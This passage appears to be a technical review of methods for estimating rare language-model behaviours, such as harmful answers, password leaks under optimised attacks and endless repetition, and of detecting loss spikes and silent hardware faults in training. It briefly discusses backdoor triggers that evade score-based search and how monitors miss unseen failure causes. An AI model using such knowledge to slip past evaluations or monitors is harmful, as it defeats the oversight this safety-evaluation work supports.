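Forecasting across queries still requires an elicitation probability for each query, and these can be too small to count. Importance sampling draws from an altered distribution in which the behaviour is common, then corrects for the alteration. If P(x) is the probability of answer x under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the altered one,

estimate = average of h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

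where h(x) is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries, an altered version does so half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely under the altered version. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, each weighted by 1/5,000. The estimate of the original model's rate is then 250/(500 × 5,000), or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 4.5% of that value. Sampling from the original model directly would take 5 million answers to be as precise.

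The real reduction in sample size is much smaller because the weights vary. Suppose that half of the original model's harmful answers are of a second kind, which the altered model gives once in 100,000 answers. A sample of 500 will usually contain none of them, and the estimate will be about half the true value. In one sample out of 200, such an answer will appear with a weight of 5, and the estimate will be about 100 times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, but its distribution has a long tail.

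Much recent work on this problem in language models builds on a simple test case from the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. A small model reads a string of random tokens, each drawn independently, and outputs the most likely next token. The task is to estimate the probability that the model outputs a particular token, when that probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to the computation of about 65,000 model runs, so simply counting how often the token appears would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

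ARC tried two importance sampling methods, which alter the input distribution to make the target output more common. One raised the probability of individual tokens that pushed the model towards the target, and the other took a random walk through whole strings. The first did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably mattered more. Both beat activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates the target's probability from that. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that leads to a given output, even though treating the output as random would immediately give its probability.

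Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They created the altered model by adding a refusal-reducing vector to the activations. To stop the importance weights from varying too much, they mixed in the original model's token probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is rough at that level, because the reference estimates came from 10,000 samples, which would include only about one harmful answer. They found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

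Pernice and Aranguri also use models between the original and an altered version. They mix the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine token probabilities, and give the original a weight α. In their tests, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers was roughly linear in α once the rate fell below 50%, so they fitted a line and extended it to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7, the estimate for the original model would be about 1 in 3,200. On 200 harmful prompts to Qwen 3 4B, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling and also beat importance sampling. They compared the methods by AUROC, based on how well each one separated prompts that produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. AUROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, so a method could score well even if its probabilities were all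 ten times too high.

One can also change which questions the model is asked. Kim and colleagues took school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, sampled some versions, and raised the probability of the values that appeared in failures. This worked because failures were concentrated. In one problem, for example, about 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The largest saving was 156-fold. But a round of sampling with no failures doesn't show which values to make more likely, so the savings apply only to rare failures that sampling can still find. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures.

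In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a version of importance sampling from statistical physics to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, continues a prompt with 100 tokens of very hard-to-read text. They multiplied each continuation's probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is a readability index and a negative λ favours difficult text. They sampled from this tilted distribution by repeatedly cutting a continuation at some point, letting the model rewrite the rest, and accepting or rejecting the result by a fixed rule. They then combined the samples from several values of λ and corrected for the tilt.

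Using about 400 million tokens for each method, Dorman and colleagues found that this method could estimate probability densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. The estimates in the extreme tail may be reliable only to an order of magnitude, since some changed by nearly 100% when the runs were made twice as long.

Some of the least readable continuations repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned them a high probability. They are still rare because ordinary continuations, though each is less probable, are far more numerous. The repetitive continuations have low surprisal, so an alarm triggered by high surprisal would miss them.

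### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If s is a score that measures how close an output is to the behaviour, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are increasing levels, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1))

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this to estimate how often models fall into endless repetition. Their score runs from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.99 or more as a failure. For Qwen3-14B, one run went as follows:

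1. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 whose answers scored highest, all at or above 0.382.
2. They made small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that took the score below 0.382, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The top 100 now scored at least 0.566.
3. Another round raised the level to 0.646.
4. In the last set of 1,000 prompts, 410 reached 0.99.

The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. The estimate took 3,700 answers, and plain sampling would have found only one or two failures in that many. Splitting needs a score that rises gradually as answers get closer to the behaviour. A planted response to a secret phrase might give no partial score, so the search couldn't tell which answers were closer to triggering it.

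The method requires only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4 exceeds a limit of 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 1 in 3,000, each at a high reasoning setting. The prompts were 40-token strings that they generated from random numbers with the help of a second model, so these are not rates for ordinary users. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Four of their estimates agreed well with plain sampling, but they did not check much smaller probabilities.

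### Why the tail of the activations can matter

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations instead of text. It uses ARC's test case and the 512 activations from which the model computes its output. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target becomes the model's top token when the score reaches zero. The method fits a distribution to ordinary activations, draws 2,000 points from it, and moves them towards the target level by level. Every move must be plausible under the fitted distribution.

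The choice of distribution matters because the result is the target's probability under the fitted distribution, not under real inputs. Parulekar and Liu first rescaled the activations to remove correlations and differences in variance, then by default gave each coordinate an independent Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom. They tested this choice on a two-layer model by varying the degrees of freedom for 12 target tokens on each of three input distributions. On strings of hexadecimal characters, the hardest of the three, the share of estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 1,000 was as follows:

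| Assumed distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

With 12 tokens, these percentages correspond to none, one, six and eleven. Some tokens may win only when a few coordinates take extreme values. This seems a more likely cause than poor sampling, since the points moved freely within each level. A value more than five standard deviations from the mean is about 5,600 times as likely under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom as under a Gaussian. If producing the target requires one such value, fitting a Gaussian to data with that heavier tail would make the estimate too low by the same factor.

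The assumed tail made little difference for English words or fragments of Python code. Perhaps those targets depend on the sum of many moderately unusual coordinates, which is close to Gaussian whichever distribution the coordinates have. Parulekar and Liu did not test this explanation. They found that the single remaining failure at five degrees of freedom disappeared when all coordinates shared one random scale, so that extremes tended to occur together.

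Their results also change what can be concluded from ARC's comparison. ARC adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities before scoring them. Without that adjustment, importance sampling did much worse, because for the rarest tokens it often found no triggering input and returned zero. In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so the unadjusted comparison is more realistic.

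Splitting was usually less biased than ARC's main activation method, which tends to overestimate, but its errors varied more between tokens. Which is better depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. Splitting also took about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for ARC's method. Parulekar and Liu used models with at most four layers and inputs made of independent random tokens, so it is unclear whether the same tail assumption would hold for a large model given ordinary text.

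### Comparing the savings

The savings reported in 2026 are hard to compare, since the studies vary different things and measure success differently.

| Study | What varies | Behaviour | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answer to a fixed request | Harmful answer | Five open models | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Answer to a fixed request | Harmful answer | Qwen 3 4B | Up to 30 times fewer, for ranking prompts |
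| Dorman and colleagues | Continuation of a fixed prompt | Text that is hard to read | TinyStories-8M | Much rarer outcomes for the same number of tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | Details of a mathematics problem | Wrong majority answer | Three small or inexpensive models | Up to 156 times fewer samples |
| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompt | Overlong or repetitive answer | Ten open models, two commercial ones | Probabilities down to about 1 in 4,000 from 3,700 answers |

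Only the first two studies cover deliberately harmful requests, and both need a less safe version of the model, which a developer can make easily but an outside customer who sees only text cannot. None of the studies confirmed a probability near one in a million for a harmful answer from a large model.

### Causes of failure that the test missed

All these methods can fail when a behaviour has a second cause that did not appear in the test. Suppose that, in the earlier forecasting example, one query in 20,000 is of a new kind that triggers the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the forecast risk would be 1 in 2,400 for the riskiest of 100,000 queries and well under 1% in aggregate. But about five of those 100,000 queries would be of the new kind, and the chance that at least one query triggers the behaviour would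 be about 92%.

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed this weakness in Jones and colleagues' method and split the forecast error into several parts. One comes from fitting a line to a few top scores and makes the forecast too high on average, even when the true tail is perfectly straight. Another comes from curvature in the tail and can make the forecast too high or too low. A third appears when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the test set lacked, and it makes the forecast too low.

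They then built tests in which this third error was likely. In one, a program had to navigate a grid, and 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. The test set contained 0.15 such grids on average and the deployment set about three, so in roughly 80% of cases the traps would first appear in deployment. In another, a language model had to keep a password secret, and the rare queries were optimised attacks. For one password, they forecast a 35% chance of a leak from the riskiest query, but the actual figure was 93%.

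Correcting the forecast with results from other passwords helped only partly, because a test set without the rare kind of query gives no information about it. A generalised Pareto fit would have the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the model to make its failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error about 60-fold in the password test. The final evaluation used new passwords but the same type of attack, so it does not show that this training would help when a cause of failure is missing from both the test set and training.

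Jones and colleagues did not test for new causes of rare outputs. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and for deployments of more than 100,000 queries they reused queries they already had. In real use, people change their requests in response to how a model behaves, which can introduce new causes. Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces, as in the example with two kinds of harmful answer.

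Gao's formula still gives a weaker guarantee. If a kind of query never appears in 1,000 independent test queries, one can be 95% confident that it makes up less than 0.3% of queries from the same source, which could still mean nearly 300 in 100,000.

### Using a forecast to plan monitoring

A forecast of a behaviour's rate can be used to estimate how many outputs reviewers must read to see it even once. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen outputs a day, they will see a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs about every ten days. If it occurs in one in a million, they will see it about once every three years, so random review would be nearly useless and an automatic detector would be necessary.

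The forecast rate also gives a rough idea of how strict the detector has to be. Jones and colleagues' average error for aggregate risk was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. With an error of that size, the true rate behind a forecast of 1 in 100,000 could be as high as 1 in 5,000 or as low as 1 in 2 million. For half of the alarms to be correct with a detector that catches 90% of the rare outputs, the false-alarm rate per output would have to be between 1 in 5,600 and 1 in 2.2 million, depending on the true rate. An operator could start with a strict threshold and relax it if confirmed cases turn out to be more frequent than forecast.

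A forecast covers only the named behaviour and the kinds of query in the test, so it is still worth looking for other anomalies when the forecast is low. A forecast also doesn't predict which answer will fail or at what point. Detectors such as those for the onset of a hallucination aim to do that.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the estimates after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries. This would require extra computation for each query checked but could reveal a new cause of failure. In the example, the fitted line predicts a query with an elicitation probability of 50% only about once in 25 trillion queries. Finding such a query among the first 100,000 would be strong evidence that the line no longer applies.

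## Finding loss spikes and hardware errors in training logs

Training can go wrong long before a model's outputs are worth monitoring, when engineers mostly have only the loss and the gradient norm in the training log. Loss spikes are easy to see there but often harmless, and a hardware error can do lasting damage while barely changing the loss.

### Scoring each loss against its recent past

*K2-V2* counts spikes with a median and MAD score over a trailing window of about 1% of the run. *K2-Horizon*, which describes six newer models from the same team, uses the same score and adds a rule for grouping high values into episodes. For a loss y,

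score = (y − rolling median) / (1.4826 × rolling MAD)

The method computes the MAD from the differences between each loss in the window and the rolling median at that loss's step, so the normal decline of the loss barely increases the MAD. An episode starts when the score exceeds 5 and ends once the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

Here is a short series, with one median (0.90) and one MAD (0.01) for all 13 steps to keep the arithmetic simple.

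| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Score | 0 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0 | 27.0 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

An episode starts at step 7. The score drops below 2 at step 8, but only for one step, so the second jump at step 9 belongs to the same episode. The episode ends when the score stays below 2 from step 10 to step 12.

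The mean and standard deviation would miss both jumps. The spike raises the mean to 0.94 and the standard deviation to 0.11, so the loss of 1.30 is only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the loss of 1.00 is 0.5 above it. No spike in this series could reach 5 standard deviations, because one value among n can be at most (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean, which is 3.3 for the 13 values here.

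A one-step spike has less effect on the standard deviation in a long window, but a spike lasting many steps can still raise it enough to be missed. Suppose a window of 2,100 steps with a normal loss of 0.9 contains 151 steps with a loss of 3. The standard deviation rises to 0.54, so a loss of 3 is only 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The median and MAD barely change, so the robust score stays above 100 if the normal spread is about 0.012.

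The score's false-alarm rate is unknown. Gaussian losses would exceed 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, but ordinary losses may not be Gaussian, and nobody has a long run that is certain to be free of anomalies on which to measure the rate. Short windows add further error. In one late stage of training the largest K2-Horizon model, the detector found seven episodes, all with peaks between 5.0 and 5.8. That stage lasted 3,500 steps, so if the window was 1% of the stage, it held only 35 losses. The MAD of 35 Gaussian values has a standard error of about 20%, which is enough to turn a score of 4.5 into one above 5.

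### The record of a 375-billion-parameter model

The largest model's main training had two phases with different data. Engineers often stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. The log therefore contains many discarded branches as well as the path that led to the final model. *K2-Horizon* scores both against the median and MAD of that path.

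| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 210,000 | 240,000 |
| Episodes on the final path | 83 | 71 |
| Episodes on discarded branches | 184 | 38 |
| Rollbacks of more than 250 steps | 29 | 11 |
| Deepest rollback, in steps | 4,217 | 3,761 |

In phase 1, 69% of the episodes were on discarded branches, so a log of only the final path would make the run look much more stable than it was. The 184 episodes include repeats, because a spike that recurs when the run replays the same steps is counted each time.

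Half of the phase-1 episodes on the final path lasted four steps or fewer. The median peak score was about 17 and the largest was about 950. In one single-step spike with a score of about 15, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07. If the normal spread was similar elsewhere, the loss rose by about 0.2 at the median peak and about 11 at the largest. In an example of the worst kind of spike, on a discarded branch, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still high when the branch ended 433 steps after the spike began.

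The timing of spikes seems to depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *K2-V2* found the vast majority of spikes in the first 40% of a run whose learning rate fell steadily. In the one K2-Horizon run with a falling rate, 91% of episodes came that early, compared with 43% to 67% in the runs with a constant rate. The run with the falling rate also trained the smallest model, so model size may explain some of the difference, but the late episodes in the other runs are still a reason to keep monitoring until the end of training.

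The median and MAD score was used to count spikes after the run. During the run, a simpler program read the latest losses every 30 minutes. It restarted training if ten consecutive losses exceeded 0.97 and the largest exceeded 1.2, and it sent a warning if five consecutive losses exceeded 0.95 and the largest exceeded 0.99. The ten-step rule ignores most brief spikes, as intended. But fixed limits fail when normal losses change. The new data in phase 2 raised the average loss from 0.88 to 1.10 at first, and it was still 0.98 at the end, so with the old limits the program would have sent warnings almost constantly.

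### Repeated spikes near step 199,500

Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again. Across ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the replay passed the steps where the earlier attempts had failed without a spike.

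More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 and progressed only after a rollback to step 200,000. The developers deliberately put no limit on repeated restarts in the monitoring program, because an engineer can infer from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint itself may be bad.

A temporary hardware fault probably wouldn't recur at the same step five times out of six. A bad batch of text doesn't fully explain the problem either, because the replay from step 196,000 went through the same steps safely (assuming it used the same batches). The more likely cause is the state of the model and optimizer at step 199,500, perhaps combined with the batches that followed.

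### How much warning there is

*K2-Horizon* tests whether the gradient norm predicts spikes, using a statistical model that accounts for recent spikes and restarts. The norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. When the logarithm of the norm in those steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps before a spike added no measurable signal, and the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

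Even the late signal predicts spikes only weakly. On the final path of phase 1, an episode began about once in 2,500 steps. A norm three standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds by about 7, so the chance of a spike at the next step would still be only about 1 in 370. Gradient norms also reach extreme values in healthy training, whatever the exact shape of the gradient noise's tail.

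A more promising signal comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The simplest rule multiplies the gradient by a learning rate η. If the loss is a parabola with curvature λ, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows whenever λ exceeds 2/η. The optimizer Adam also divides each gradient by the square root of v, a running average of past squared gradients. When gradients shrink, v falls and the updates grow relative to the gradients.

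Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, argue that spikes occur because v reacts too slowly. With the usual setting of 0.999, v has a memory of about 1,000 steps, so it can keep falling even after the gradients have started to rise. They measure the curvature along the current gradient g:

curvature score = gᵀHg / |g|²

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, rescaled to account for Adam. A spike should begin when the score exceeds 2/η.

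In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, batch noise made the raw score unreliable. Bai and colleagues therefore took the lowest score of three consecutive steps, which matched all seven spikes in the run. Because those three steps include the one after the step being judged, the measure confirms a spike more than it forecasts one. In a smaller network, the largest curvature in any direction crossed the limit five epochs (passes through the data) before a spike. But it is less specific, and in another small test it crossed the limit ten times with only seven spikes.

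The score also exceeded the limit at a spike in a model with 187 million parameters. Before the spike, some layers had unusually small gradients, which an alarm for large norms would not detect. But the calculation takes a lot of compute for much larger models. Many large language models set the decay rate for v to 0.95 or lower, so v averages over about 20 steps or fewer, which should make this kind of spike rarer.

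Slow failures leave more time for a warning. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs that look healthy for most of training and then get steadily worse. They recomputed the model's output scores in 32-bit arithmetic and compared them with the 16-bit scores used in training. The difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. The size of the output scores was a poorer signal because it also grew in runs that computed the output layer in 32 bits and never failed. The models were small and trained at raised learning rates, so the warning time in a normal large run is unknown. The 8-bit run that failed slowly also showed early signs, as its kurtosis left its usual curve long before the gradient norm spiked.

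In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and learns from a program that grades them. One piece of software usually generates the model's answers and another computes the updates, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch is a warning signal specific to reinforcement learning. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the standard deviation of the ratio between the two probabilities over all tokens in a step.

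In a model with 30 billion parameters, the mismatch nearly doubled, from 0.014 to 0.027, as training became unstable. In a conventional 7-billion-parameter model, it rose only about 2% over the same number of steps, so each kind of model needs its own baseline. When Dong and colleagues deliberately gave unlikely tokens too much weight, the mismatch grew and performance fell, and stronger distortions made the mismatch grow faster. The mismatch is therefore worth logging, but these results do not establish that it grows before performance falls.

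Another approach is to forecast whether a run is prone to spikes. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, approximated each layer of a language model by a simple linear model and simulated its training from a saved checkpoint. The simulation correctly predicted that a risky setting of Adam would cause spikes. It could hardly predict the exact step of a spike, because two runs that differed only in their random starting weights spiked at different times.

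They attribute spikes to heavy-tailed inputs, but in their simple model each input is Gaussian and only the scale differs between inputs, as in the earlier examples of pooled gradients. In their experiments, runs that used the same batches had the same ordinary fluctuations in loss but not the same spikes. Subtracting the loss of a second model on the same batches would therefore remove much of the normal noise, which could make spikes easier to detect.

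### Hardware errors without an error message

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error. Causes include manufacturing defects, ageing parts and radiation. Error-correcting codes protect numbers in memory, but they can't detect mistakes made during a calculation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites reports that silent data corruption disrupted Google's Gemini training every one to two weeks and a 54-day run at Meta six times.

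The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. Training often uses a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes a number by less than 1%. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the number by 2^(2^j). Flipping bit 3 turns 0.005 into 1.28, and for bit 6 the factor is about 2 × 10^19. When many chips train a model together, they average their gradients, so one corrupted gradient can affect every copy of the model.

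Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits inside matrix multiplications while training a 60-million-parameter model on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent measurably changed the model's loss. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, usually had little effect, but errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity.

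Rare faults barely changed the loss after 1,000 steps. The loss was 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault at every step, 4.77 with faults on one step in ten, 4.33 on one in a hundred and 4.30 on one in a thousand. But the final weights always differed from those of an otherwise identical run without faults. Real faults are even rarer, so a normal loss is weak evidence that the hardware is healthy.

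Experiments on machines with real faults gave consistent results. Altenbernd and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Ma and colleagues trained models on defective computers from a production cluster. The faults silently changed gradients and weights, led models to different solutions, and caused loss spikes during fine-tuning. Checksums on matrix multiplications, the kind of test that Khosla calibrated, mostly failed to detect the faults, probably because the faults were in other parts of the chips.

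Some problems with unknown causes also don't show up in the loss. *K2-Horizon* reports that a 3.7-billion-parameter model suddenly lost about 28 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another, with no spike in the loss. Both scores recovered by the next test.

### Checking a suspicious update by repeating it

Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the updates to the weights. For each group of weights, they take the root mean square of Adam's updates, and R is the largest result in any group. After a fault, R jumped at once and the loss rose gradually over the following steps. The alarm rule is

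change in R > μ / (a × √(rise in gradient norm))

Here μ is the average change in R during the first part of training, and a, set to 0.05, controls the sensitivity. The limit is 10μ if the gradient norm rises by 4 and 2μ if it rises by 100. An infinite or undefined norm always raises an alarm.

After an alarm, the program repeats the step with the same data and weights. A healthy chip should give the same answer, while a chip with a temporary fault will probably give a different one. A test of this method covered 10,000 steps, with faults that occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps each.

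| Parameters | Runs | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 12 | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 6 | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without protection, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector slowed training by about 1% or less and raised no false alarms on the fault-free runs, which total 210,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the false-alarm rate is below about 1 in 70,000 steps with 95% confidence, by Gao's formula.

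The test was easier than real use in some ways. The faults were in the parts of the backward pass where they do the most harm, and the test switched them off while the program repeated a step. A permanently damaged chip might make the same mistake twice and pass the check. The rule also has weaknesses that a median and MAD score would avoid. One jump a thousand times the usual size during a 1,000-step warm-up would double μ. The limit depends on the absolute size of the gradient norm, so it is 10μ if the norm triples from 2 but 39μ if it triples from OPEN-1B's median of 0.129. No change in R can raise an alarm if the norm is finite and does not rise.

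### Lasting damage with a small spike

The size of the first disturbance does not reliably predict the final damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two language models with 124 and 135 million parameters. On 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They recorded the largest increase in loss during the run and the increase that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between runs without faults.

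Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each token attends to the others, barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest increase by the end. Errors in the feed-forward blocks and in the values, the information that attention copies between tokens, caused larger immediate jumps that mostly faded. Attention weights must add up to 1, which limits how much wrong queries and keys can immediately change the output, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result. The location of an error mattered much less in the backward pass.

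Xia and colleagues therefore protect each part differently. Their system computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other errors in the forward pass, it measures how much each block changes the size of the activations on each chip, subtracts the median change on the other chips, and scores the difference using the median and MAD. All the chips have the same weights at any step, so the others stay an up-to-date reference as the model learns. The highest score points to the faulty chip.

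For the backward pass, the system multiplies the loss by a power of two, which makes the gradients larger. A bit flip tends to enlarge a small gradient because many of its exponent bits are zeros. Larger gradients have more ones there, so a flip is more likely to shrink them, which does less harm. In tests on models with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters, the whole system kept training close to normal under rare faults, and training still converged under frequent faults that made unprotected training diverge. The protection slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%, more than the update monitor, but it covers errors in queries and keys, and nobody has tested the monitor on those.

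### What to do after an alarm

The cost of a false alarm depends on the response.

| Response | After a false alarm | Weakness after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the gradient | One healthy update is smaller | A wrong direction stays wrong |
| Skip the batch | The model misses some useful text | The spike may come later |
| Repeat the step | The run loses the time of one step | A permanent fault or a bad model state may give the same result |
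| Return to a checkpoint | The run repeats up to hundreds or thousands of steps | The same spike may return |

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, usually 1, and keeps its direction. Clipping a normal gradient does little harm, so the limit can be low. In the 375-billion-parameter run, clipping acted on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1, far more often than spikes began. Altenbernd and colleagues found that without clipping, one huge gradient could make Adam's running average infinite and stop learning. With clipping, faults still caused bumps in the loss. If the norm is infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by zero, so the batch has no effect and the model's weights keep moving in the direction of previous updates. The clipped norm would be logged as zero at that step, so an alarm needs the norm from before clipping.

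Skipping the batch that triggers a spike may not remove the underlying cause. Chen and colleagues skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent average and restored the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but spikes soon returned. They used small models and learning rates high enough to provoke spikes, but the result is consistent with the K2-Horizon replays, in which training from an earlier checkpoint got past steps that had repeatedly failed. OPEN-1B's skipping rule was harmless by comparison because it applied to only two batches.

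Removing individual tokens stopped the spikes. In one run, ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses was enough to stop them, but the model then learned more slowly, perhaps because rare and useful text also has a high loss. At the peak of one spike in the same experiments, a single token had a loss of 610, which would add only 0.002 to the average over a batch of 262,144 tokens. Logging the highest token losses as well as the average would reveal such values.

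When a hardware fault is possible, the best first response is to repeat the step, because a false alarm wastes only one step and the result helps identify the cause. The K2-Horizon run saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so returning to the latest one loses about 125 steps on average. An operator who repeats single steps instead could accept about 125 times as many false alarms for the same lost time. If the repeated step gives the same result, the operator can let training continue and return to a checkpoint only if the loss stays high. *K2-V2* likewise continues through narrow spikes and returns to a checkpoint for wide ones. If the spike comes back after a return to a checkpoint, the next attempt should start from an older one.

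In the reinforcement learning runs of Dong and colleagues, training collapsed even when they restarted from earlier checkpoints or used different batches. They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which the mismatch distorts the training objective and the distorted objective increases the mismatch. Their most successful remedies changed the training method. Correcting each token's weight for the mismatch slowed the mismatch's growth, and limiting updates over whole answers instead of single tokens avoided the abnormal growth.
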